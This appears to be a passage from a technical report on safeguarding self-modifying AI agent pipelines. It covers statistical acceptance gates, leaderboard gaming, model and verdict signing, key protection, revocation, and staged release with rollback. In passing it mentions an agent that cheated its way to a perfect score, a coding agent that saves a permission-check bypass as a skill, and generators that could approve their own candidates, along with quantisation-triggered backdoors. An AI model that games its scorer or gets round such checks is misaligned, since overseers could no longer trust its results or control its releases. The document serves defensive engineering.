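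Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard for machine-learning competitions that shows a new best score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so participants learn almost nothing from a string of small, lucky gains. Blum and Hardt prove that the displayed scores stay accurate even when participants use earlier scores to choose later submissions, and they tested the method on real Kaggle submissions. They describe the usual remedies, limiting how often people may resubmit and how precisely they see their scores, as "poorly understood heuristics". The same criticism applies to a nightly cap on candidates that is chosen without considering the size of the test set.

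A participant with several accounts can also weaken the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company gains the same advantage by splitting its nightly loop into ten pipelines, each with its own quota, so the quota has to cover everything one developer runs against the same test.

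### A shrinking error budget instead of a cap

Lonkar's framework, Evidence-Governed Evolution, sets no limit on the number of candidates. The developer chooses the acceptable risk $\alpha$ of any false acceptance over the whole life of the loop, and each candidate uses up part of it. If each candidate faces $R$ tests, a test on candidate number $j$ may use

$$\frac{3\alpha}{\pi^2 j^2 R}$$

for the audit and the same amount for checking the scorer. These shares add up to $\alpha$ however long the loop runs. The hundredth candidate receives one ten-thousandth of what the first received, so it needs stronger evidence. The pipeline may not restart the count after a rejection or a rollback.

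A candidate must beat the incumbent by at least the smallest useful margin on fresh tasks. Because the everyday scorer may be biased towards the candidate, the evaluator draws a separate calibration sample and scores it with both the everyday scorer and the trusted reference procedure. The gate subtracts a cautious estimate of the difference between the two sets of scores from the measured gain. Each candidate needs its own calibration because a change in output style could change the scorer's bias.

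The developer also lists protected capabilities, which may not fall more than a set tolerance below a fixed reference version. This prevents the slow decline that the Infinity Machine's gate allows. Each new reference version must pass a separate test against the one it replaces, and the permitted losses add up. With a tolerance of 2 points for candidates and 1 point for each of three replacements, an accepted version can be at most 5 points worse than the original reference version.

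These guarantees require a lot of data. Lonkar calculates how much for three tests, a 5% total risk and a real effect 10 points above the passing threshold. The first candidate requires 84,564 observations per test and the hundredth requires 231,929. About four fifths of the observations are for calibration, which would be prohibitive if the reference procedure relied on human graders.

In simulations with a scorer that overstated gains by 25 points, a gate without calibration accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns, while the calibrated gate accepted none. With the smallest samples, the calibrated gate rejected between a quarter and a half of the good candidates. When Lonkar drew the calibration data from a different population, in which the scorer overstated gains by only 5 points, the calibrated gate accepted a harmful candidate in every campaign. The guarantee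 therefore depends on calibration tasks that resemble the audit tasks. It also assumes independent observations, and several tasks from one user's session would not be independent. Nobody has yet shown in a real agent that these conditions hold or that the method is affordable.

### Tests that can stop at any time

An audit of fixed size wastes effort on candidates that are clearly good or bad after a few hundred tasks. Stopping an ordinary test as soon as the results look good is unsafe, because the candidate may only have been lucky up to that point. An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate no matter when the evaluator stops.

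The gate in PACE works like a betting game that starts with a stake of 1 and counts only tasks where the candidate and the incumbent get different results. A win for the candidate multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The gate promotes the candidate if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row or a longer run with some losses. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are at best fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in twenty. In the noisy experiment where the simple gate accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, the PACE gate accepted fewer than one.

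The 5% risk applies to each candidate separately, so a hundred worthless candidates could still produce up to five false promotions on average. Keeping the risk for the whole night at 5% would require raising the stake to 2,000, or 19 straight wins. ZayxShawn used the same 40 problems throughout each run. The proof does not cover what the generator learns from this reuse, although the reuse caused little trouble in the experiments.

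*SGM* describes a Statistical Gödel Machine, which controls the risk across a whole series of changes by dividing a fixed error budget among them. So far, *SGM* (2025) supports it with only a short demonstration on a finite pool of changes. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on it in SEA, a system developed at the bank JPMorgan Chase. With a total budget of $\delta_0$, the test numbered $k$ may use

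$$\frac{\delta_0}{3.39\,k\,\ln^2(k+1)}$$

If the total error budget is 5%, the first test gets about 3.1% and the hundredth about 0.0007%. SEA runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and computes a lower bound on the gain. It accepts the change if this bound is no worse than a small tolerated loss. It records each round's decision and the error budget spent in a certificate. An accepted change probably does little harm, but it may not be an improvement.

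Even this weaker guarantee is unproven for the full system. Each statistical method is sound on its own, but Sengupta calls it an open conjecture that they remain sound when combined in a self-modifying loop. One difficulty is that an accepted change alters the conditions in which the agent later works. SEA corrects for this, but the correction depends on a constant that the developer has to assume.

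The practical evidence for the gate is thin. Sengupta tested SEA on 52 software-repair tasks but switched the gate off in the main runs, because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 for the other controllers combined. In a separate run with the gate on, it accepted no edits, yet the run solved 36 tasks, the most of the 13 configurations tested with GPT-5.5. A control run with the same settings solved 29. Sengupta attributes the difference to chance, though extra attempts may also have contributed, since SEA can keep a good repair found by a candidate it rejects. In either case, a rule that promoted the top score would have chosen a configuration that had accepted no edits. The seven-task difference between runs with the same settings also weakens SEA's main result, in which the full system solved five more tasks than the control.

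### Twenty-seven private variants

Companies can exploit the same kind of luck when they report results to outsiders. The website Chatbot Arena publicly ranks AI models by the votes of users, who compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site let some developers test many variants privately and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the vision leaderboard.

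To measure the effect of luck, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The simulation is less helpful because the paper puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 variants in another.

Arena, the site's operator, replied that the simulated gain came from an arbitrary choice of variance. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows. According to The Decoder, Arena called it "a positive thing" if such testing helps developers match users' preferences.

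A developer who publishes the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of chance difference, so the overlapping intervals do not rebut the complaint. The two sides disagree less about the size of the effect than they appear to. The identical copies had intervals of about ±21 points, which suggests a standard error of about 11. At that standard error, the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high. Arena's figure implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible for a model with more votes. Arena is also right that testing different variants can find a better model, although the winning score will overstate how much better it is.

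Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena was defending its own product. *The Leaderboard Illusion* later appeared at NeurIPS, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference.

Singh and colleagues proposed a quota, for example three private variants per developer at a time, and permanent publication of every score. Arena instead promised that, if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release. The policy of LMArena (2025), as the operator was then known, still allows multiple private variants and marks the released model's score as preliminary until it has "enough" new votes.

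Fresh votes serve the same purpose as auditing one finalist, and they can remove the effect of luck without a quota. This works best if the old votes no longer count. If a model keeps 3,000 old votes and gains 2,000 new ones, three fifths of the original error remains in the average. New votes can't correct a bias that the voters share. If voters favour confident answers over correct ones, 27 rounds of private feedback help a developer find the variant that best exploits this.

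### What the quota should count

A quota has different effects depending on whether it counts candidates generated, audits, promotions or computing.

| Quota on | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | The number of chances to find a lucky or inflated score | Versions tried and discarded inside one candidate's development |
| Audits | False acceptances through luck, and what the generator learns from held-out data | Any amount of screening on public tasks |
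| Promotions | How often the incumbent changes, and how much there is to review | How many candidates competed for each promotion, and how large each change is |
| Computing | The total search effort, including hidden tries | More tries from cheaper models or more efficient code |

A generation quota needs a rule for whether failed runs count. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) counts every complete run of a generation procedure declared in advance against the quota, including runs that return no valid change. Otherwise a generator could try many versions and report the poor ones as failures, so that only the good ones counted.

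Even with this rule, a generator can search within a single run by writing 1,000 versions, testing them on public tasks and submitting the best as one candidate. A fresh audit would correct a score that was high by luck, but not one raised by a bias that the public and held-out scorers share. Among 1,000 versions, at least one would almost certainly be an inflater. A computing quota would count the extra work if the developer reports all of it.

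A candidate can also search within each task by making several attempts. Suppose an agent solves a task 20% of the time and can tell when it has succeeded. If it makes five independent attempts and submits a successful one, its pass rate rises to 67%. This is a real gain for the user, but each task may cost up to five times as much. To show whether the agent has become better or only more expensive, the gate has to compare versions at equal cost, which the fixed dollar budget in AIDE² ensures.

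A promotion quota has a similar gap because one candidate can bundle fifty changes. Ganesan's limit of 12 files per change restricts each bundle's size, but a few lines in one file can still change how the whole agent behaves.

### What a quota costs

A smaller batch gives the pipeline fewer chances to find a real improvement. The loss may be small, or even become a gain, if the developer uses the saved computing for better tests. Suppose that the nightly loop can afford 50,000 task runs, that real gains vary by 1 point around zero, and that errors are independent. Leaving aside the cost of writing the candidates, the winner's expected real gain is:

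| Candidates | Tasks per candidate | Expected real gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 1.27 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 500 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.46 |

Twenty well-tested candidates do better here than a hundred poorly tested ones. Testing all candidates on the same tasks reduces the noise and makes somewhat larger batches worthwhile.

The calculation changes if useful discoveries are rare and large. Suppose one candidate in 200 improves the agent by 10 points and the rest do nothing. A batch of 100 contains such a candidate 39% of the time, and a batch of 10 only 5% of the time. The 500-task screening test would usually pick it out, because its expected score of 70% is well above the 65.5% that the best of the others would reach by luck. A strict generation quota would therefore lose most of these discoveries, while a limit of five audits would lose few, since a candidate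 this good would almost always reach the final five. The developer can then screen a large batch, as long as the scorer is hard to exploit.

A quota of 50 candidates would have halved the main AIDE² run and lost little except the later gains on the programming-contest benchmark. This single run is only a rough guide to how much improvement a quota would prevent, because another run might have found its best change in the second half.

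Strict acceptance rules can also discard real gains that the generator has already found. In one of ZayxShawn's experiments, the generator could raise accuracy by about 18 points by removing a bad instruction. The simple gate gained the full 18 points, but 17% of the edits it accepted were harmful. The betting gate gained 14 points and accepted no false improvements. A more conservative method that reduced the permitted error as the run went on, at its strictest setting, missed all of an improvement of about 57 points.

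## Signing models and test results

A test result applies only to the files that the evaluator tested. Before release, someone may convert those files to another format, copy the wrong folder or add a late fix. An agent with write access may also change them. With digital signatures, the machine that will run the model can check that it has the tested files and that the right parties approved them.

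### How digests and signatures work

SHA-256, a common way to compute a digest, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different digest. Some files must share a digest, because there are more possible files than digests, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take about $2^{128}$ attempts, or roughly ten million years at $10^{24}$ attempts a second. A generator that could find such pairs could submit a harmless file for testing and then put a harmful one with the same digest into use.

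A digest does not show who computed it, and anyone who can replace a file can probably replace the digest stored beside it. A signature solves this problem with two keys. The signer uses a private key, which nobody else has, to turn the digest into a signature. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to produce a new one.

RSA, an old and widely used method, works by taking remainders. With a public key $(n, e)$ and a private key $d$, the signature $s$ on a digest $h$ and the test that verifies it are

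$$s = h^d \bmod n, \qquad s^e \bmod n = h$$

In a small example, $n = 33$, $e = 3$, $d = 7$ and the file's digest is 4. The signer computes $4^7 = 16{,}384$ and divides it by 33, and the remainder, 16, is the signature. The verifier computes $16^3 = 4{,}096$ and divides it by 33, and the remainder, 4, matches the digest. If someone has changed the file and its digest is now 5, the check fails. Anyone could work out this private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but a real $n$ has more than 600 digits and nobody can factor it in practice. Model-signing tools often use elliptic curves instead, which rely on different mathematics but give the two keys the same roles.

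### One candidate, two signatures

A version of an agent consists of many files. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a single signed manifest that lists every file with its digest. The digest of the manifest, or root digest, then identifies the whole version. In the nightly loop, a candidate would go through four steps:

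1. The builder, a service that the generator cannot edit, assembles the candidate's files, writes the manifest and signs it.
2. The evaluator checks that signature and computes the digests again from the files it is about to run, without relying on the builder's figures.
3. After the test, the evaluator signs a verdict that contains the root digest. If the verdict named only "candidate 62", someone could attach it to other files with that name.
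4. The deployment system computes the digests once more, from the files on its own disk. It loads the candidate only if the files match the manifest, both signatures come from approved keys, and the verdict is a pass that has not expired.

A thief with only the builder's key could sign altered files but would have no signed verdict from the evaluator for them. Losing the evaluator's key is more dangerous because the builder signs every candidate, including the bad ones, so a thief could sign a passing verdict for a candidate that had failed and release it.

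### What the signatures must cover

The manifest has to include everything that affects how the agent behaves, and the verdict has to identify the test.

| Part | What could go wrong if the signatures leave it out |
|---|---|
| Weights, including adapters | A different model could run under the old approval |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads | The same weights could receive different input |
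| Configuration | The agent could run with less time or a different reasoning setting |
| Prompts and templates | New instructions could change the agent's behaviour |
| Harness | The agent could skip a check or follow a different workflow |
| Tools and their permissions | The agent could gain access it lacked in the test |
| Scorer and test-set versions | Two scores of 66% could come from different tests |
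| Parent version | Engineers could not find what inherited a fault |

Developers often sign only some of these parts. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates an attack on systems in which the signature covers the weights but not the templates and metadata. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent the attack. Exclusion lists can create the same gap on a smaller scale. The model-signing tool ignores Git's version-control files, which is reasonable only if the agent never reads them.

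Some parts have no file that the developer can sign. If the agent calls another company's model over the internet, the developer can record the model's name and date but cannot compute a digest of its weights. The provider could change the model without invalidating any signature, so the developer has to repeat the test from time to time.

Here is an example verdict for a candidate that passed the screening of 100 candidates and the audit of five finalists. The digests are invented and shortened.

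```
root digest:    sha256:9f2c...41ab
parent:         sha256:03d7...e6c8
scorer:         sha256:b81e...7790
test set:       audit tasks, version 31 (3,685 tasks)
candidates:     100 screened, 5 audited
candidate:      2,432 passed (66.0%)
incumbent:      2,211 passed (60.0%)
verdict:        pass (required gain: 5 points)
approved for:   limited release
release number: 118
expires:        14 October 2026
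signed by:      evaluator, key 4
```

The record should include the number of candidates, because the same score is weaker evidence when the version was chosen from more candidates. The parent's digest links each version to the one it replaced, forming a chain back to the first.

### Versions that nobody tested

A developer can follow all these steps and still run something the evaluator never saw. For example, the developer might add an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts a model to a task. This leaves the base model's files and digests unchanged. If the deployment system checks only the base model, it will accept the modified agent, which may behave quite differently.

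Memory is harder to control because a working agent may write to it all day. Gong and colleagues imagine a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check and saves it as a skill, which would happen after the evaluator had signed the verdict. The developer can load a signed copy of the memory at the start of each job and discard whatever the agent adds, but then the agent learns nothing between releases. As a compromise, the developer can let the agent keep notes but treat every new skill as part of the next candidate. Notes can still affect behaviour, so the verdict would cover only part of the agent.

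Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory, changes nearly all the weight files. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied quantised models on Hugging Face in GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer. Of the 200 most-downloaded repositories, 198 contained a suitable file, and none came with a record of everything an outsider would need to repeat the conversion and get identical files. This is partly because GGUF has no field for the software settings used in the conversion. The missing records are not evidence of tampering.

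Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight quantised files from four of these repositories, all by one publisher. The published descriptions were enough to reproduce only one. When they added two missing details, a compiler setting for rounding and the precision of each part of the model, they reproduced seven exactly on the type of processor found in most PCs and servers. They could not reproduce the publisher's calibration file, which guides the rounding of the weights, even from the same text. Using their own version changed 141 of the 335 parts of one model, so a publisher has to supply the original file.

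Honest conversions on different machines can therefore produce different files, which makes tampering harder to detect. In a model with 1.1 billion quantised weights of the main type, Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million small random changes could pass as ordinary variation. Deliberately placed edits, too small for any of their statistical checks to detect, made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Using the same rounding setting everywhere removed nearly all the honest differences in their tests, so any edit would then show up as a changed digest. This caused no measurable loss of quality in the one model they checked.

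An exact match shows only that the conversion was faithful. Researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave after a faithful quantisation. The evaluator therefore has to test the quantised copy and sign a verdict that includes that copy's digest. A company that ships four formats needs four tests, although some could be shorter than the first.

### The standards and what each adds

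OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from an industry body called the Open Source Security Foundation, is a standard format for the manifest and its signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists the digest of every file in a model and carries one signature over the whole list. Signing doesn't change the model's files, so it works with any model format. A signer can use an ordinary key, a company certificate or Sigstore.

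Sigstore is a signing service that replaces the long-lived private key with a login. A person or an automated job proves its identity to a provider such as Google or GitHub and receives a certificate valid for about ten minutes. The signer then signs the files with a temporary key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log that accepts new entries but no deletions. The documentation for Sigstore's signing tool, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), advises signers to watch the log for signatures they did not make. The log cannot prevent someone from misusing an identity, and it reveals misuse only if someone checks it.

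in-toto is a format for attestations. Each attestation names some files by their digests, gives the type of claim and then states the claim, so an evaluator can use it for a verdict. OMS already puts its manifest in an in-toto statement. But version 1.1.1 of the signing tool, from October 2025, only reserves space for further information about the model. The evaluator's verdict would therefore need its own attestation. Cosign, another Sigstore tool, has a general-purpose format that could hold it, according to Sigstore.

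SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) covers how the builder made the files. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that its provenance record includes the builder's identity, the build instructions and settings, and the digests of the inputs. SLSA grades the build process by level. Level 1 requires a provenance record, and Level 2 requires a hosted build service that signs it. At Level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build steps. This separation matters in a self-modifying pipeline because an agent may have written some of those steps. Older descriptions, including the one in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), list a Level 4 that the current build levels omit.

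The Update Framework covers the last step, in which a machine selects what to install. Separate keys sign the list of approved files, a frequently renewed timestamp, and a root record that names the other keys and the number of signatures required. The machine rejects an expired record or a version number lower than the last one it accepted. Sigstore uses the framework to distribute its trusted keys. PyPI's *rh model signing*, the page for Red Hat's version of the model-signing tool, recommends the same method for private Sigstore installations.

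### Who signs models now

Several publishers sign their models, but few systems refuse unsigned ones. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs them just before publication, so the signature doesn't protect against changes made between training and signing. Checking the catalogue's copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 with NVIDIA's certificate, for example, confirms that NVIDIA published the files, but not that Meta trained them.

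IBM has released signatures for Granite models, partly to gather feedback, and its *Signature verification* tells users which IBM identity to expect. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, tried signing uploads automatically. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle among the hubs with OMS built in but describes the work as a prototype and an experiment.

Users who download signed models mostly have to check the signatures themselves. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) finds real adoption of signing by publishers, but says that enforcement is still manual when a server downloads a model. One exception is a Sigstore add-on for Kubernetes, software that many companies use to manage their servers. The add-on checks signatures before selected programs start, and Red Hat includes it in a product. Kliukovkin has proposed a built-in check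 for KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes, but the proposal was still under review in July 2026. Red Hat labelled its own signing tool a tech preview in April, according to PyPI (2026).

All these examples concern models that a company publishes or downloads. They show little about whether AI companies sign model versions inside their own pipelines, where a candidate would need a signature before anyone outside the company had seen it.

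### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature on a manifest proves that someone with access to the private key signed that list of files and that the listed files have not changed since. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. If someone put a backdoor into the model during training, the signature will still be valid, and verification will fail if an accidental change to the files removes the backdoor.

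The evaluator's signature also proves who signed the statement "2,432 of 3,685 passed", but not that the test took place or that the scorer was right. One Darwin Gödel Machine agent got a perfect score by cheating, and a signature on that score would have proved only that nobody had changed it afterwards. A signature also cannot prove that a company is running the signed version on its own servers. That requires separate evidence from those machines.

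A signed approval is a lasting record of who approved what, so it could just as easily be evidence against the signer as for them. CoSAI therefore goes too far in claiming that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". This accountability is useful because, if an evaluator signs a verdict that turns out to be false, other parties can identify the evaluator and stop accepting its signatures.

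### A signing key the pipeline can use

If the evaluator's private key is in a folder that the generator can read, the generator can approve its own candidates. The deployment system will not detect this, because the signatures are valid.

A hardware security module or smart card reduces this risk by doing the signing internally and never releasing the key. Sigstore's model-signing tool supports such devices. They protect the key from copying, but a program with permission to use the device can still get a signature on anything. An unattended pipeline also needs the device's PIN, which the tool can read from a file. If the generator can read that file and reach the device, the hardware adds little protection.

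The device should therefore be on a machine where no candidate code runs. A small program there can compare each request with the evaluator's own test records before it signs. The developer must buy the devices, keep a spare in case one fails and control who can touch them.

Signing with a login has a similar weakness. For an automated job on GitHub, the identity Sigstore uses includes the path of the file that defines the job. If the generator can edit this file, it can change what the job signs without stealing a key. Reviewers have to protect the file as carefully as a key.

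### Automatic signing of whatever passes

Protecting a signing key does not keep bad candidates from being approved if the program using the key signs everything it receives. The Kaggle prototype signed whatever a user uploaded, under that user's identity. The signature shows which account a model came from, but users could easily mistake a "signed" label for a sign of quality.

The 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds is a better example of automatic signing than of a leaked signing key, which is what CoSAI cites it for. The attackers inserted malicious code while the company was building its software, and its normal process then signed the result. The nightly loop has the same weakness if the evaluator signs every candidate with a high enough score, because a candidate that inflates its score also gets a valid signature.

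Requiring several signers reduces the damage that one mistake or one stolen key can do. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, each signer is unavailable on 5% of nights, and all these events are independent.

| Signatures required | Chance of enough compromised keys in a year | Nights when a release has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | 1% | 5% |
| Both of two signers | 0.01% | 9.8% |
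| Any two of three signers | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Requiring two of three signatures is safer than relying on one signer and causes fewer delays, but the developer has to maintain three keys. The benefit mostly disappears if all three keys are on the same server, or if the signers all rely on the same scorer's result, because a false score will then lead them all to sign. At least one signer needs different evidence, such as an audit by another team.

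One of the signers can be a person, but then the pipeline is no longer a closed loop, and a person who has to approve a hundred candidates a night will probably stop reading them. Developers can accept automatic signatures for further testing and require a person's signature only for general release.

### Verification that can be switched off

A signature gives no protection if the deployment system loads models that fail the signature check. Kliukovkin's proposal for KServe has an "enforce" mode, which prevents such a model from starting, and a "warn" mode, which lets it start and reports the problem. Kliukovkin intends "warn" as a temporary aid for companies introducing signatures and says that it does not guarantee integrity.

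The system also has to refuse a model if the signature is missing, the checking program crashes or the list of trusted keys is unavailable. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the storage could get around the check by deleting the model's signature. But any of these faults can then stop the service from starting, and an attacker can cause one on purpose. Kliukovkin accepts this trade-off.

The switch between the two modes needs protection too. In Kliukovkin's design, teams can have their own settings, but only administrators of the whole system may change them. In a self-modifying pipeline, the switch and the checking code must stay outside the part of the harness that candidates may rewrite.

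A correct check can also come too early, because another program may change the files before the system loads them. CoSAI recommends verifying immediately before loading. Kliukovkin's design checks the files once, when the model's container first starts, and makes them read-only for the model server, but other programs that share the storage could still alter them. If only the server restarts, it loads the files again without a new check.

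Checking a model's digest need not take long. Kliukovkin measured the time to download 140 GB, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters, and compute its digest. Computing the digest during the download added less than 0.1%, while computing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the machine had to read the data from disk again. These tests ran on a single machine and did not include verifying the signature.

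### Replay of an old approved version

Suppose the evaluator approved a version in March, and in June someone found that it leaked customers' data. The March files are unchanged, so their signatures are still valid, and an attacker who controls the storage could supply them in place of the current version. As CoSAI writes, signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, but Kliukovkin points out that the distributor can still substitute an older model by the same signer, or a different one.

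The deployment system can block most substitutions by requiring a particular model name and a release number at least as high as the last one it accepted. A new server has no previous number to compare, so it also needs a recent signed statement of the current release. The timestamp in The Update Framework serves this purpose. Kliukovkin's proposal checks the name and, where available, the version, but leaves open how to require a recent signature. If the developer has a good reason to return to an older version, the evaluator can sign a new approval for it under a higher release number.

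An approval may also end up attached to a release it was not meant to cover. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* notes that Sigstore's log records who signed an artifact but not who distributed it, so the signature stays valid wherever someone copies the files. The example record therefore states that the approval covers only a limited release.

### Slow revocation

When an evaluator withdraws an approval, the notice has to reach every machine, and machines that check signatures only when they load a model may keep running the bad version for weeks. An expiry date on the approval limits this time if the deployment system also checks the date while the model is running. With a seven-day approval, a machine that doesn't receive the notice runs the bad version for up to a week, or three and a half days on average if withdrawals come at random times. A one-day approval reduces the average to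 12 hours, but the evaluator then has to renew every approval daily, and good versions will also stop if its signing service is down for more than a day.

Sigstore's ten-minute certificates limit how long someone can use a stolen temporary key, but a signature made within those ten minutes stays valid afterwards because the log records the signing time. The approval therefore needs its own expiry date.

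If an evaluator's key is stolen, someone has to decide which approvals to keep. If the developer knows when the theft happened, it can use the log to separate the signatures made before the theft from those made later. If not, the evaluator may have to retest every version in use. Regularly comparing the log with the test records makes it more likely that a theft is discovered early. For example, if the log holds 101 verdicts but the evaluator ran only 100 tests, the extra verdict needs an explanation. A public log lets competitors see who signed something and when. A company can keep its log private, but outsiders then depend on the company to report what it contains.

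Replacing the evaluator's stolen key requires a change to the root record. The Update Framework lets the developer require several signatures for such a change and keep the root keys offline, so a thief who has only the evaluator's key cannot replace it with another. This slows the response to a theft, because the holders of the root keys must retrieve them and sign the change before any machine will accept the evaluator's new key.

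In a loop, withdrawing one version is rarely enough. If engineers find a fault ten nights after it entered, up to ten later incumbents may have inherited it. The parent digests identify those descendants, but not which of them still have the fault. The evaluator can test each descendant for the fault, or the developer can withdraw them all and lose up to ten nights of improvements.

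## Releasing a new version in stages and withdrawing it

A version that passes its tests and has valid signatures can still fail in real work, because no test set contains everything customers ask for. Developers limit the damage by releasing the version in stages and extending its use only while the results stay good.

The first live stage is called the canary, after the birds miners took underground as an early warning of dangerous gases. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's guidance on keeping large services running, describes it as a time-limited comparison in which part of the service runs the new version and the rest stays on the old one as the control. If a fault in the new version makes 20% of its requests fail and the canary handles 5% of the traffic, the fault affects only 1% of all requests. The small share limits the harm to users but also makes the fault harder to see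 in the total error rate, so engineers have to record errors separately for each version.

### Four stages and who can stop them

Suppose that the coding agent from the nightly loop handles a million requests a day. The developer could plan its release like this:

| Stage | Exposure limit | Measurements | Stop if | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Copies of 5% of requests, with no effect on users | Disagreements with the incumbent, attempts at forbidden actions, cost | It attempts one forbidden action, or costs 1.5 times as much | The monitoring program or any engineer on duty |
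| Small share | 1% of requests, then 5%, and only actions that someone can undo | Failed tasks, edits that users reverse, permission violations | Its failure rate is 0.2 points above the incumbent's, or it commits one serious violation | The same |
| Wider use | 25%, then all requests, with the old version on standby for 30 days | The same, plus faults that appear days after the work | The same limits, or total failures pass a fixed ceiling | The same, plus customer support |
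| Commitment | All requests, with no old version on standby | Late faults from the past 30 days | Any serious fault is still unexplained | The evaluator, by refusing to sign the final approval |

Anyone listed in the last column can stop the release alone, but only the evaluator can restart it. Stopping a good version for a day usually does less harm than running a bad one. Candidates must not be able to alter the code that withdraws versions, just as they must not be able to alter the gate.

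Google calls copying live requests "teeing". It gives the new version realistic input, but the two versions can still affect each other, for example through a shared cache that makes the new one look faster than it is. An agent is harder to shadow than a website. The new version's file edits have to go to a throwaway copy, and once the two versions have made different edits, the user's next message is a reply to the current version only. Shadow running therefore tests the first steps of a job better than the later ones.

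Google recommends watching for clear signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, in the smallest live stage. Measurements that need more data can wait for a larger stage. Google suggests using perhaps a dozen metrics at most, because noisy ones cause false alarms, and operators who get too many may ignore the canary or switch it off. Both versions should run at the same time. If the new version runs at the weekend and the old one ran during the week, a difference in their results may come from the users.

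### Seven stages for an AI component

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, adapt staged release to a robot that receives new versions of skills such as grasping and placing objects. Their pipeline has seven stages:

1. Registration records the new version without making it active.
2. Compatibility validation checks whether the robot's software can still call the skill, whether existing safety rules cover it, whether it behaves as expected and whether the robot can recover if it fails.
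3. Sandbox evaluation tests it in isolation, including with noise and delays.
4. Shadow deployment runs it beside the active version on live input, without control of the robot.
5. Gated activation gives it control, possibly with restrictions.
6. Online monitoring watches for changes in performance and behaviour.
7. Rollback restores the earlier version if necessary, and an audit record closes the case.

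The pipeline limits exposure by restricting the settings in which a new version can be used. A skill may be acceptable in simulation, need restrictions on a real robot and be unacceptable near people. The pipeline has no stage in which the new version gets 5% of the work, because two versions cannot control a single robot arm at once.

The second stage is meant to catch changes that look harmless when each action is checked separately. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a new grasping skill succeeds more often but grips 40% harder and skips an optional alignment check. Every grasp stays within the force limit, so a monitor that checks single actions detects no problem. But the robot's recovery procedure relied on the alignment check, so that procedure no longer works.

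The team tested the pipeline on a simulated arm, with some deliberately faulty upgrades. When every upgrade went straight into use, 60% of the activations in the final round were unsafe. With the full pipeline, there were no unsafe activations in any of 15 runs. Sandbox tests found 60% of the regressions, and shadow running found the other 40%, including every case in which a skill retried too often under live timing.

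The pipeline's safety came with a larger loss of task success than the paper suggests. Task success was 65.5% with no upgrades, 72.9% with unchecked upgrades and 67.4% with the pipeline. On these averages, the pipeline kept about a quarter of the gain, but results varied so much between runs that the difference from unchecked upgrades could be chance. The researchers also built the faulty upgrades to match the four kinds of incompatibility that the pipeline checks for, which makes them easier to catch than faults nobody had thought of.

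Rollback, the last control in the pipeline, restored a safe working state in only about 80% of attempts, even in a simulator. Qin and colleagues estimate that the rate would drop to 58% without the earlier check that recovery is possible. They calculated this from recorded runs and did not rerun the pipeline without the check. A developer who relies on rollback should rehearse it before giving the new version any real work.

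Replaying recorded work can replace some live exposure. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent writes new rules for itself after a failure. Each rule takes effect provisionally while software outside the agent replays up to three recorded failures and up to two sessions with results worth protecting. The software keeps a rule that improves at least one of the failures, provided no measured result drops by 0.05 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. In 211 of the 383 rejections that followed replay (55%), the rule had fixed its target but damaged something that used to work, so a test of the target alone would have let it through.

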